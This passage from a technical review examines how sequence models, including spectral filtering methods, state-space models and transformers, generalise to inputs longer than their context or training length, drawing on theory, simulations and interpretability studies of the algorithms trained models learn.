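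Without that knowledge, a sensible choice is the polynomial whose largest absolute value over all possible eigenvalues is smallest. Among polynomials with leading term α^n, this is the Chebyshev polynomial, whose absolute value is at most 2^{−(n−1)} between −1 and 1. Its zeros are spread across that interval, while those of the differencing polynomial are all at 1. The table compares the two.

| Polynomial | Largest size from −1 to 1 | Size at 0.999 | Sum of coefficient sizes |
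|---|---|---|---|
| Differencing once | 2 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Differencing twice | 4 | 0.000001 | 4 |
| Chebyshev, n = 2 | 0.5 | 0.498 | 1.5 |
| Chebyshev, n = 10 | 0.002 | 0.0018 | 6.6 |
| Chebyshev, n = 20 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 43 |

Differencing greatly shrinks old contributions from eigenvalues near 1, but it amplifies those from negative eigenvalues. For an eigenvalue of −0.999, differencing twice multiplies the old contributions by nearly 4. The Chebyshev polynomial works about equally well across the whole interval, but it needs more terms to match differencing near 1.

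With enough terms, the learner can ignore the old inputs. The simpler of two algorithms that Marsden and Hazan analyse uses the last n outputs and learns coefficients for only the most recent inputs. If each input has size at most 1, the old inputs in z_t add up to at most 16,384 × 2^{−(n−1)} over a horizon of 16,384, which is below 0.09 for n = 19. Doubling the horizon requires only one more term, so for real eigenvalues the necessary context grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, while T^q grows as a power of it.

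More terms also bring larger coefficients. The learned coefficients on recent inputs then have a wider range of possible values, which raises the regret of online gradient descent. The error from measurement noise grows too. With ten terms, noise of variance 1 adds an expected squared error of about 12.7, twice as much as with double differencing.

Complex eigenvalues are harder to handle. A four-step cycle, for example, has the eigenvalue i, the square root of −1. The Chebyshev polynomial with n = 10 has size 6.6 at i, so the transformation magnifies the cycle instead of suppressing it. The theorems therefore allow only eigenvalues very close to the real line.

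That restriction is severe in practice. For a single output, the regression theorem requires the angle of each eigenvalue (in radians, measured from the positive real axis) to be at most 1/(32 log₂(2T³))². For a sequence of a million steps, this allows only cycles longer than about 24 million steps. Under this condition, the average error falls at least as fast as T^{−2/13}, apart from logarithmic factors and constants. Ignoring those factors and constants, a million steps would reduce the error to 0.12 of its starting level.

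For the combination with spectral filtering, Marsden and Hazan claim a faster rate of T^{−3/13} in their introduction, but their theorem gives T^{−1/39}, which is still 0.70 after a million steps. They call this second theorem "rather weak" and say that its proof relies mostly on the preconditioning, not on the special properties of the filters. The result is more useful for explaining how past outputs can shorten a system's memory than for estimating how well the algorithm will perform.

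### Cycles, unstable systems and nonlinear systems

Fixed polynomials work for many systems because they don't depend on the eigenvalues. When a system has only a few difficult eigenvalues, the learner can instead learn a few autoregressive coefficients specific to that system. *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Ran-Milo, Assos and Hazan, 2026) uses such coefficients to handle cycles and even components that grow exponentially, provided the inputs keep the outputs bounded.

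Their algorithm learns coefficients for k past outputs, a short window of inputs and a set of spectral filters. The number k counts the components that neither fade quickly nor have an ordinary eigenvalue between −1 and 1. A system with a thousand slowly fading components and one seven-day sine wave has k = 2, because a sine wave satisfies

y_t = 2cos(2π/7) y_{t−1} − y_{t−2}.

The number of learned parameters is roughly proportional to k, up to logarithmic factors in the sequence length, and doesn't depend on the thousand other components. Ran-Milo and colleagues also prove that any predictor built from filters with bounded coefficients needs at least k filters.

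The combination is difficult because the autoregressive coefficients can be exponentially large in k. If ten such eigenvalues are close to 1, for example, one coefficient is about 252. The coefficients apply to the whole output, including the slowly fading part, so they magnify any error in the filters' approximation of that part. The algorithm therefore needs much more accurate filters and a learning rule whose regret depends only on the logarithm of the coefficient sizes. Online gradient descent has a regret bound proportional to the coefficients' range, which would be too large to be useful here.

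*Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Dogariu, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) applies the filters to past outputs as well as inputs, which lets the algorithm handle disturbances in the state and some nonlinear systems. The proof divides the possible states into small cells and describes the movement between cells by a linear system with an enormous number of dimensions. The size of this system doesn't by itself weaken the guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the hidden dimension.

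The difficulty depends on the eigenvalues. If a system repeats a fixed list of d arbitrary values, the linear version has d eigenvalues spread around the unit circle, and any algorithm needs at least d parameters to store the list. Dogariu and colleagues prove that their learner's total error stays small for systems with only a few such cycles. This extends the range of systems the learner can predict, but it doesn't show that a short context is enough for them, because the learner filters the whole past.

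### Next-token models with a bounded context

In a linear dynamical system, recent outputs summarise the earlier ones that a short context leaves out, but in other sequences they need not. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, prove that in such sequences a limited context can make two reasonable goals incompatible.

Consider a next-token predictor that someone uses to make decisions, such as how much stock to order given a demand forecast. The predictor should match its training distribution. Its predictions should also lead to decisions with low regret against the best fixed action in hindsight, even if the sequence is nothing like the training data. The best fixed action needs no context, so this setting isn't asymmetric regret. Context length still matters because the model has to detect that its predictions are failing.

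With an unlimited context, a simple change to any model achieves both goals. At each step, the new model computes the regret the original model would have had on the sequence so far. As long as that regret stays within the range expected from chance, the new model gives the original predictions. If the regret exceeds that range, the new model switches permanently to predicting each token roughly in proportion to how often it has occurred. Decisions based on these frequencies, with a little randomness, have low regret on every sequence. The switch rarely happens on data from the training distribution, so the two models generate almost the same distribution of sequences.

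Mohri and colleagues prove that, with a context of L = T/2, there is not always a low-regret model close to the original. For some models with this context, every other model with the same context either differs from the original by more than 1/24 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) or has an average regret above 1/24 on some sequence.

For example, two sources might both start with L random bits. In the first source, each later bit copies the bit L steps earlier, and in the second, each later bit is the opposite of the bit L steps earlier. Any window of L bits looks like random coin flips in both sources, so no predictor with context L can tell them apart, even though the same L bits are always followed by opposite bits in the two sources. On a sequence of 2L bits from the second source, a model of the first gets every bit in the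 second half wrong. It gets about a quarter of all the bits right, while a fixed guess gets about half.

A model that ignores the window and guesses at random has low regret on both sources, but it no longer resembles the original model. The difficulty is keeping the original predictions where they work and abandoning them where they fail. In this example, one extra token of context is enough, because it lets the model check whether the previous bit copied the bit L steps before it.

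In general, Mohri and colleagues show that a model with context L′ can stay close to the original while its average regret falls roughly as 1/√(L′ − L). The constants are large, so for a sequence of a million tokens, the bound on regret with 1,000 extra tokens of context is about 0.47 per step. That is hardly better than no guarantee when each correct prediction scores one point. With 10,000 extra tokens, the bound is about 0.16, and the total variation distance from the original model can be as low as 0.0001.

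They also trained small transformers on sequences of 1,024 bits, in which each of the first 512 bits was 1 with probability 1/3 and each later bit with probability 2/3. A model that learns this pattern gets about two-thirds of the bits right, compared with half for the best fixed guess, so its regret is negative. They then trained another transformer on a mixture of these sequences and sequences on which the first model had high regret. The new model kept a regret of about −0.16 on the original pattern and had almost no regret on the other seven test distributions. Its next-token probabilities differed from the first model's by 0.020 on average, little more than the 0.016 between two ordinary models trained from different random seeds.

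The training and test sequences in this experiment had the same length, and the context covered the whole sequence. The experiment therefore tests the result for unlimited context, not whether a transformer could learn the switching rule on short sequences and apply it to longer ones.

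## Experiments that test the online theory

The theorem for one autoregressive term doesn't cover a range of eigenvalues, but the algorithm may still work for them. To test this, Marsden and colleagues simulated linear dynamical systems with eigenvalues in and around this range. They also trained small neural networks built from spectral filters on short sequences and tested them on longer ones.

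### Simulated linear systems

Each simulated system had 512 hidden dimensions and no noise. The sequences were T = 16,384 (2¹⁴) steps long, and the learner used 24 filters. The excluded range depends on the context length. Marsden and colleagues based the range on a context of T^{7/8}, or about 4,871 steps, which puts the range between 0.99975 and 0.999997.

In the first experiment, half the eigenvalues lay between 0.90 and 0.99975 and the other half between 0.999997 and 1. As the context approached 4,871 steps, the learner did almost as well as the best predictor with the full context, as the theorem predicts. With a context of 128 steps, it consistently failed. This failure is also compatible with the theorem, because the excluded range is wider for a shorter context. For 128 steps, that range starts at 0.9905 and would contain about 24 of the 512 eigenvalues.

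In the second experiment, all the eigenvalues were inside the range, and learners with a limited context no longer matched the full-context predictor. When the researchers added a second autoregressive term and again drew every eigenvalue from inside the range, even a context of 128 steps was enough to match the full-context predictor.

Marsden and colleagues suggest that the failures could be a "partial converse" to their theorem, meaning that the limit is real and not just a weakness of the proof. The one-component system from the previous section supports this if its eigenvalue is 0.9998, which is inside the range. Suppose the input is 1 for the first 8,192 steps and 0 afterwards. Once a context of 128 contains only zeros, a learner with one autoregressive term can only repeat the previous output.

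By then the true output is about 4,000 and falls by 0.02% per step, so the learner is wrong by about 0.8 at first. Its squared errors over the rest of the sequence total about 1,500, compared with a √T of 128. A predictor with the full context can avoid nearly all of this loss. So can a learner with two autoregressive terms and a context of 128, because it extends the downward slope and is wrong by less than 0.0002 per step. The limit therefore applies to the one-term algorithm, not to short contexts in general.

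The error caused by a short context also depends on the input. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) proves that, for a random input series whose strength at every frequency lies between m and M, cutting off the correct weights after L steps raises the expected squared error by between m and M times the sum of the squares of the lost weights. For independent random inputs with variance 1, m and M are both 1. A constant input has all its strength at frequency zero, so no finite M applies. The table gives the typical size of the part of the output that a predictor with the correct weights misses, again for an eigenvalue of 0.9998.

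| Context | Autoregressive terms | Constant input | Independent random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | One | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 4,871 | One | 0.34 | 0.004 |
| 128 | Two | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |

Random inputs largely cancel out, so a single component loses little even with a short context. In a system with 512 components, the losses can add up, and their total depends on the matrices B and C. An eigenvalue inside the range therefore makes failure possible but not certain.

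The test of two autoregressive terms was also easier than it looks. The excluded range is hard only for the one-term version, though Marsden and colleagues drew the eigenvalues from it to make the test as hard as possible. With two terms and a context of 128, the missing part is largest for eigenvalues near 0.992, where it is over ten times as large as anywhere in the tested range. The method would probably succeed even there, because the missing part is still small. Adding noise would be a more serious test, because a second autoregressive term can amplify it.

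### The spectral transform unit

*Spectral State Space Models* (2023) turned spectral filtering into a neural-network layer called the spectral transform unit, or STU. The layer takes a sequence of vectors u₁, u₂, … and computes

y_t = Σ_j M_j⁺ Σ_i φ_j(i) u_{t−i} + Σ_j M_j⁻ Σ_i (−1)^i φ_j(i) u_{t−i}.

The filters φ_j are fixed, and training adjusts only the matrices M_j⁺ and M_j⁻. The M_j⁻ terms, which have alternating signs, cover negative eigenvalues. The layer is linear, so a network needs nonlinear steps between its STU layers to solve most tasks. These steps make the loss non-convex, so the regret bounds don't cover the network as a whole.

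The original STU also had an autoregressive component. Marsden and colleagues left it out, as later implementations had, and used a two-layer design from *Flash STU* (2024). They point out that any length generalisation in these networks must therefore come from the filters. But without that component, the networks lack the past outputs that the proofs rely on.

Leaving out past outputs also makes long memories harder to represent. The filters are designed to approximate the response (1 − α)(1, α, α², …), but without an autoregressive term the layer has to produce the unscaled response (1, α, α², …). Song, Yin and colleagues show in *Elastic Spectral State Space Models for Train-Once Budgeted Inference* (2026) that this multiplies the approximation error by 1/(1 − α), which is 1,000 when the eigenvalue α is 0.999.

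The neural tests also fall outside the scope of the theorems, because they measure whether a network trained on short sequences works on longer ones with its weights fixed. Their results would therefore neither confirm the theorems nor count against them.

### Recalling a single token

The first neural task was a simple version of induction heads, a standard test of recall. Each sequence consists of blank tokens, except for a special flag and the token right after it, which the network has to recall. That token comes from a vocabulary of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Marsden and colleagues gave the networks filters of length 256, trained them on sequences of various shorter lengths and tested them on lengths up to 256.

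Some networks stayed accurate up to 256, but the results varied widely between random seeds, and the researchers say the networks generalised "very inconsistently". This is a weak result for such an easy task. Everything else is blank, so a running total that counts blanks and the flag as zero would contain the answer at any length.

The long filters may explain the variation. Suppose a layer has 24 filters and trains on sequences of 16 tokens, so that training uses only the first 16 entries of each filter. For one input and one output channel, training then adjusts 24 coefficients to fit only 16 weights. Many settings of the coefficients give the same 16 weights but different weights on older tokens. The network's random starting values partly determine which setting it learns.

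Marsden and colleagues acknowledge that Mamba generalises much further on induction heads and doesn't need to know the test length in advance. They attribute this to its nonlinear selection mechanism, which they say makes training slower and more complicated. *Flash STU* points to a similar difference on a selective copying task with 128-token sequences. The paper suggests that Mamba probably learns to select the relevant tokens, while the STU finds a linear solution that also works for that instance of the task.

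### Tensorised filters and copying

In the second task, the network has to copy a string from the start of the sequence. The string uses four symbols and takes up a third of the sequence, with blanks after it. A sequence of 64 tokens has about 21 to copy, and one of 256 has about 85. If the copy comes at the end, the distance between each token and its copy also grows, from about 43 steps to about 171. A filter that has learned to look back 43 steps would find the wrong token in the longer sequence.

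The ordinary STU did not generalise to longer sequences on this task. Marsden and colleagues therefore tried tensorised filters, each of which is a product of two short filters. For a total length of 256, the short filters have length 16. The tensorised filter divides the past into 16 chunks of 16 steps, and its weight for an input from a + 16b steps ago is

φ_i(a) φ_j(b).

The first factor depends on the input's position within its chunk, and the second on which chunk it is in. For example, 37 = 5 + 2 × 16, so an input from 37 steps ago gets the weight φ_i(5) φ_j(2). Exponential decay has the same structure, since α³⁷ = α⁵ × (α¹⁶)².

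This structure could help with longer sequences because all the chunks share the first factor. A training sequence of 64 tokens fills four chunks, so training uses every entry of φ_i in each of them. At 256 tokens, the network can reuse what it learned within a chunk. An ordinary filter has a separate entry for each of the 256 steps, and training on 64 tokens uses only the first 64.

Tensorised filters can also represent more patterns than ordinary ones. In ordinary exponential decay, a weight that falls by 10% per step must fall by 81% from one chunk to the next. Tensorised filters can combine any decay within chunks with any decay between them. For example, the weight could fall from 1 to 0.21 within each chunk and return to 1 at the start of the next.

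A tensorised filter computes a fixed weighted sum of past inputs, so it is linear and works the same way at every step. Marsden and colleagues describe such systems as nonlinear or time-varying, which isn't quite right. A linear dynamical system with 16 hidden dimensions and complex eigenvalues could produce the same repeating weights, so the extra patterns are cycles that a symmetric matrix can't produce.

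Networks with tensorised filters did better on both tasks, and the gains were larger when the training sequences were shorter. They generalised almost perfectly on copying. Marsden and colleagues say their theory does not explain this improvement. Their theorem for tensorised filters has the same eigenvalue conditions as their theorem for ordinary filters with two autoregressive terms, and the two kinds of filter generalised equally well on simulated linear systems.

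They conjecture that the networks improved because the new filters are more expressive. Sharing between chunks may also have helped, but it doesn't easily explain why the gains grew as training sequences got shorter. Sharing should help less with shorter sequences, since a training sequence of 16 tokens fills only one chunk and so gives no information about how to combine chunks.

The comparison changed the number of filters as well as their structure, because the tensorised network had k² filters and the ordinary one had k. The ordinary network also had trouble learning to copy long sequences even when it trained on them, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the task better at any length. Giving both networks the same number of filters would help to separate these effects.

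Future tests could also reintroduce past outputs. Marsden and Hazan report that transforming the targets with a fixed combination of past outputs improves both linear methods and recurrent neural networks. But this might not help with copying, because the previous token of a random string doesn't help predict the next one.

### Training on 30 steps and testing on 50

Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*, tested length generalisation directly on linear systems. They compared a state-space model of the same type as Mamba with a small transformer based on GPT-2. They trained both models on 10,000 randomly generated systems, each with five hidden dimensions and three noisy outputs, to predict the next outputs from those so far. They then tested the models on 10,000 new systems with the weights fixed, so the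 models had to infer how each system behaved from its outputs alone.

The training sequences had 30 steps and the test sequences 50. Up to step 30, the two models had similar errors. After that, the transformer's error clearly increased, while the state-space model's stayed fairly stable.

The extra steps required little new from the predictor. The largest eigenvalue of each system had size 0.95, and the variance of a component with that eigenvalue reaches 95% of its final value within 30 steps. The systems' states at step 50 were therefore much like those at step 30. A predictor that used only the last 30 outputs would probably have remained accurate.

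The transformer's failure may instead come from its position encoding. GPT-2 normally learns a separate vector for each position, and training on 30 steps would leave the vectors for later positions at their random starting values. A sliding window of 30 steps could avoid this. Tang and colleagues mention sliding windows but object that they need more computation and that existing guarantees don't extend to them.

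The models' sizes are also hard to compare. The state-space model had 662,000 parameters and the transformer had 3.3 million. But the transformer's two GPT-2 layers, of width 64, contain only about 100,000 of these. Most of the rest probably belong to GPT-2's table of word vectors, which doesn't help to predict numbers. The state-space model may therefore have had more parameters it could use for the task.

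Tang and colleagues also prove a generalisation bound for state-space models, but it assumes that training and test sequences have the same length, so it doesn't predict the result at 50 steps.

### Later spectral models

Galanti, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Spectral Distillation* that past outputs can replace a longer context. They trained STUs to predict linear systems from the last 512 inputs and outputs. In their asymmetric systems, the largest eigenvalue had size 0.999, so a component could retain 60% of an input's effect after 512 steps. With a training method called Online Newton Step, the mean squared error was still below one millionth, so a longer context could hardly have improved it. These asymmetric systems typically have complex eigenvalues, which the theorems of Marsden and colleagues don't cover.

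The symmetric systems in the same experiment are a weaker test of memory. Their 64 eigenvalues came from the whole interval between −0.999 and 0.999, so the largest magnitude among them would typically be about 0.984. At that rate, almost nothing of an input remains after 512 steps.

After training, Galanti and colleagues converted the STUs into recurrent models using a method from *SpectraLDS* (2025), which approximates each filter by a combination of exponential decays. A filter of length 512 has no weights for inputs more than 512 steps old, but an exponential decay continues indefinitely, so the converted model can run beyond the filter length. Training on 512 steps doesn't guarantee that its weights for those older inputs are correct.

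They also trained these models to imitate expert controllers for simulated robots. On one walking task, the converted STU earned an average reward of 6,466, compared with 6,956 for the expert and 4,766 for a directly trained linear model of about the same size. In this test the model's own actions affected its later inputs, so mistakes could build up. But unlike a model continuing its own text, it received new observations of the robot at every step.

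Song and colleagues trained a much larger language model, with about 1.3 billion parameters, on 30 billion bytes of text. They varied the number of filters from 2 to 32 but kept the sequence length at 2,048 bytes. There seems to be no published test of whether a spectral language model of this size stays accurate beyond its training length.

There also seem to be no independent replications of the STU results on induction heads and copying. Marsden and colleagues plot accuracy averaged over seeds, so a replication with separate results for each run would show how often the networks generalise.

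## What length tests say about the algorithm a model has learned

Studies of activity inside trained networks show that a model that fails on longer inputs has sometimes learned the algorithm anyway. Researchers often conclude from such failures that it has not. Henry and colleagues write that length generalisation is thought to reveal whether a transformer has learned "an underlying algorithmic solution, as opposed to length-dependent heuristics". Several recent designs extend well but imperfectly to longer inputs, which *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) takes as a sign that they don't faithfully implement an algorithm.

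### Three explanations for one failure

A model that learns to add numbers of up to ten digits may get 12-digit sums wrong for several reasons. It may have learned rules that work only at the training lengths, such as a separate rule for each length. It may add and carry correctly but pick out the wrong digits when there are more of them. Or it may pick out the right digits, add and carry correctly until its internal values move outside the range that occurred in training, causing errors in later layers.

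All three models could get the same score on 12-digit sums, but one would expect them to differ in other ways.

| Explanation | Inside the network on longer inputs | Errors | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that work only at the training lengths | The steps used on short inputs are missing | Answers may follow a consistent but wrong rule | About as much data as the original lengths needed |
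| Correct procedure, faulty lookup | The same steps, with attention on the wrong digits | The right operation on the wrong digits | A few longer examples |
| Correct procedure, unfamiliar internal values | The same steps on the right digits, with values outside their training range | Correct early steps, then more and more mistakes | Brief training on such values, or none if someone restores familiar ones |

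A model's errors on longer inputs may not be enough to show which algorithm it learned. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) describes 100 models that learned to judge directly whether a relation holds between two items, with training examples up to five steps apart. At greater distances, the models rejected nearly all the true relations. If half the test relations were true and the models rejected the false ones too, their average score would be about 50%, the same as guessing. Rejecting nearly everything would fit a learned rule that distant items are unrelated, but the paper attributes it to the models' output scores becoming very negative at longer distances, which is closer to a value leaving its training range.

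Quick repair is also ambiguous evidence. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) cites work by Jelassi and others (2023) in which a small number of long training examples substantially improved performance on longer inputs. Those examples might have repaired a lookup or taught the model a new rule. State passing, the brief extra training in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, is better evidence that unfamiliar internal values cause the failure, because it changes the initial state without adding longer sequences.

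### Shortcuts that give exact answers

The word "shortcut" has added to the confusion. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied how transformers simulate automata. A recurrent network can update the automaton's state after each symbol. A transformer with eight layers can't make 100 updates one after another, but it can combine them in pairs.

For parity, each bit means either "flip the answer" or "leave it". One layer can work out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring bits, the next can combine pairs into groups of four, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 bits, because 2⁷ is 128. Liu and colleagues prove that a solution of this kind exists for every automaton, and that many automata need only a fixed number of layers at any length.

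"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the input length. A shortcut can be correct for every input of a given length, so finding one doesn't show that the model failed to learn an algorithm.

In one set of experiments, transformers with 1 to 16 layers were trained on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length. The networks trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they could not have memorised the answers.

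A model could take a shortcut on parity by counting the ones and looking up the answer for that count, as the model in the 30-bit experiment by Anil and colleagues seemed to do. On longer strings, some counts are rare in training even when every string is random. For example, about 99.8% of random 100-bit strings have between 35 and 65 ones. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones, accuracy did fall as the proportion moved away from one half.

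Unfamiliar positions contributed to the errors on longer strings. Liu and colleagues shifted the position numbers at random during training, so that every position in the test had already occurred. This improved accuracy but did not make it perfect, and neither did removing the position encoding. An LSTM stayed perfectly accurate on the same tests, as did a transformer that wrote a scratchpad and had a built-in bias towards recent tokens, which guided it towards updating the state one step at a time.

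The evidence from inside these networks is limited. Liu and colleagues found attention heads that averaged evenly over the input. In a task about moving along a line with two ends, they found heads that located the most recent visit to an end, as a construction in one of their proofs does. They could interpret only a few simple models and don't claim that the networks generally use the constructions in their proofs.

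### Two ways to track a state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated whether language models update a state step by step, use some other algorithm, or rely on a collection of narrow heuristics. A 2024 analysis had concluded that a network trained on the board game Othello relied on such a collection.

The task was to follow a series of shuffles of three or five objects and give the arrangement after each one. The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles and fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on 90% of them. They also trained other sizes of Pythia and GPT-2, some from random starting weights.

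Researchers used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another, to identify the procedure. They changed the first shuffle in a sequence, ran the model, then restored the original activity for the first t tokens at one layer. If this brought back the original answer, the model was still using information from those tokens at that layer. The number of tokens that must be restored grows by one per layer if the model works step by step, and doubles with each layer if it combines shuffles in pairs.

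Li and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the current arrangement from the activity at each layer. Both methods pointed to the same two procedures: some models combined the shuffles in pairs, while others first worked out parity (whether the arrangement was an odd or even number of swaps from the start) and then combined shuffles in pairs to work out the rest. They found no evidence that the models updated the arrangement step by step.

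Attention patterns supported the distinction between models that compute parity first and purely pairwise models. In a model that computed parity first on three objects, one head gave significantly more weight to odd shuffles than to even ones at 90% of the lengths tested. The highest figure for any head in a purely pairwise model on the same task was 3%.

Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then declined steeply. The purely pairwise models generally stayed accurate at greater lengths. In the models that computed parity first, parity was still correct at lengths where the full arrangement was wrong. With three objects, correct parity leaves three possible arrangements instead of six, so a model that guesses among them is right a third of the time. A test that scores only the full arrangement can't detect that part of the procedure still works.

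The pairwise models are this study's clearest counterexample to the usual inference that a model that fails on longer sequences hasn't learned a general algorithm. Combining shuffles in pairs is a general algorithm, limited only by the number of layers. In the ideal version, the 12 layers of the 160-million-parameter Pythia would be enough for 4,096 shuffles. The trained models failed far earlier, probably for some reason other than a lack of layers. Li and colleagues caution that any model using the procedure must show these patterns, but that showing them doesn't prove a model uses it. The patterns also don't identify which part breaks on longer sequences.

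Models with the same score can differ in whether their solutions extend to longer sequences. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on progressively longer sequences, and all five became perfect at 25 shuffles. When training moved to 50, the two models that used a pairwise solution extended it, while the three that computed parity first did not extend theirs.

### Separate rules or a harder lookup

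The case for length-specific rules comes mainly from the amount of data that transformers need. To measure this, Ebrahimi and colleagues define a sharing factor:

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

Here N_n is the number of examples a model needs to learn the task at length n alone, and N_joint is the number it needs to learn all lengths from 2 to L together. If κ is well above 1, examples of one length help with the others. If κ is about 1, the model gains nothing from learning the lengths together.

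On addition modulo 5, transformers had a κ of about 1 or less in all three formats tested. Their κ was lowest, at 0.28, when the model wrote out the running totals after the input. In that format, learning the lengths together took between three and four times as much data as learning them separately. An LSTM and another recurrent model had κ values far above 1 in two of the three formats. Across models and formats, a higher κ was associated with success at twice the training length.

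Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. But they infer this from how many examples the models needed, not from activity inside the networks, and some of their results suggest a different reading. When every input had ten numbers, about 30 examples with running totals were enough, out of nearly ten million possible inputs. At each step the model adds one number to the previous total, which gives 25 possible combinations. A model learning a separate addition rule for each position would have seen only about 71% of these combinations at each one, so it probably used the same rule at every position.

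The length of the input changes where the model finds the next number to add. If every input has ten numbers, that number is always the same distance back from the total being written, but if lengths vary, the model has to compute the distance for each input. A low κ may therefore reflect the difficulty of learning a lookup that works at several lengths, rather than separate rules for addition.

Position coupling could help decide between these interpretations, because it gives each number and its running total the same position label. If κ rose well above 1 with these labels, the lookup would have been the main difficulty, but if κ stayed low, separate rules would be more likely.

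### Moving a state from a short run into a long one

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) compare short and long inputs most directly, in *Beyond the Training Horizon*. They trained looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, to follow chains of relations. Each input gives a starting item and a list of relations, as in "start with Anna, go to her employer, then to its city". Training used lists of at most 11 relations and gave feedback only on the final answer. The networks had three layers and no position encoding.

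One of the two designs, MR-Loop, runs through its layers once for each input token. Liang and colleagues found that it keeps the current item at the last token and applies one relation per loop. On inputs with 14 relations, they could read the correct intermediate item from that token every time. When they replaced the token's state with one from a different input, the network usually applied the next relation to the other input's item. The procedure therefore still worked beyond the training length.

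The network failed on inputs with 29 relations. From the 12th to the 19th relation, it took the correct next step only 5.5% of the time. The researchers then replaced the state at the last token with the state from the same loop of a run on only the first 19 relations. This raised accuracy to 83.6% without changing the weights or the relations.

A rule that works only at the training lengths can't explain this result, because the network could take steps 12 to 19 once it had a usable state. The result is consistent with a correct procedure working from an unfamiliar state. The last token attends to the whole list, so the extra relations could have disturbed its state before the network reached them.

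The lookup also got worse. MR-Loop distinguishes relations it has yet to apply from those it has already applied, and Liang and colleagues isolated the internal signal for this distinction. In inputs with 19 relations, giving the 14th relation its "already applied" state reduced accuracy to 9.4%. Adding the signal back restored accuracy to 93.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. In longer inputs, the signal's strength was about 28 up to the 15th relation, but fell to 16.1 by the 21st and 9.1 by the 23rd. The same network can therefore have both a faulty lookup and an unfamiliar state.

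The other design, DR-Loop, stores each intermediate item at the position of its relation. When the network ran for several more loops before using an item, its score for applying the next relation fell from 0.650 to 0.038, although a probe could still read the correct item 96.9% of the time. Adding one fixed pattern of activity raised the score to 0.698. A probe can therefore find the right value in a network that can't use it, so finding correct values at long lengths doesn't show that the procedure still works.

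### Correct answers without the intended steps

Success on longer inputs can be misleading too. Liang and colleagues also trained networks on a chain of multiplications:

s_k = (s_{k−1} x_k + 1) mod M

With M = 50, MR-Loop answered correctly on chains longer than those in training. But the researchers could read the earlier intermediate values only weakly, and the values became clear mainly near the end of the chain.

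Such a solution is possible because some steps discard information. If the last two multipliers are 10 and 5, a value s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, which is always 6 modulo 50, so nothing earlier in the chain affects the answer. With random multipliers, the last 20 determine the answer more than 90% of the time, and the last 30 do so more than 98% of the time. A model that used only the last 30 would therefore score above 98% on chains of 300, although it could not carry a value through 300 steps.

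The experiments don't show that MR-Loop uses such a window, since it may store the earlier values in a form that the readout misses. But MR-Loop extended to longer chains for all five composite values of M and for only one of the three primes. If M is prime and no multiplier is a multiple of it, different starting values always lead to different answers, so no information is lost. This suggests that discarding information makes the task easier. Length tests are therefore more informative on tasks such as parity and shuffling, where no step discards information.

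Even on those tasks, a model may fail just beyond the longest test. Huang and colleagues construct a series of transformers for the task of copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. For each length n, one transformer is correct up to n/2 and wrong at n. The failure can therefore begin at any length without requiring an ever more complex network, at least by their theorem's measure of complexity. The construction relies on attention that changes with absolute position, and it doesn't show that training produces such transformers.

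Training can produce a recurrent network that fails only on sequences much longer than those it was trained on. The running-sum network's accuracy, for example, fell only at more than 100 times its training length. Success at five or ten times the training length therefore doesn't show that a model will work at every length.

### Predicting failures in new conditions

Evidence about a model's procedure can help researchers decide which conditions to test. If a network computes parity by counting ones, they should vary the number of ones as well as the length. If MR-Loop's signal for which relations it has applied weakens, they can measure that signal on progressively longer inputs. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the signal's decline also suggests where errors might begin, though other parts of the network can fail earlier.

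Researchers may have to check which procedure each trained model has learned. Li and colleagues found that GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two procedures, and that the order of the training data alone could determine which one a model learned. Models first trained on parity went on to compute parity separately, while those first trained on artificial documents with recurring topics learned the purely pairwise procedure.

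The differences appeared early in training, so developers might be able to identify a model's likely limits before training ends. However, Li and colleagues classified the models in these later experiments by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, not by their internal activity. The experiments therefore don't test whether inspecting a network at its training length can predict how it will handle longer inputs.

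None of these studies shows that the same procedures operate when a large language model processes a long document. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use these procedures to follow situations described in ordinary language, and Liang and colleagues call for tests on larger models and more natural tasks.
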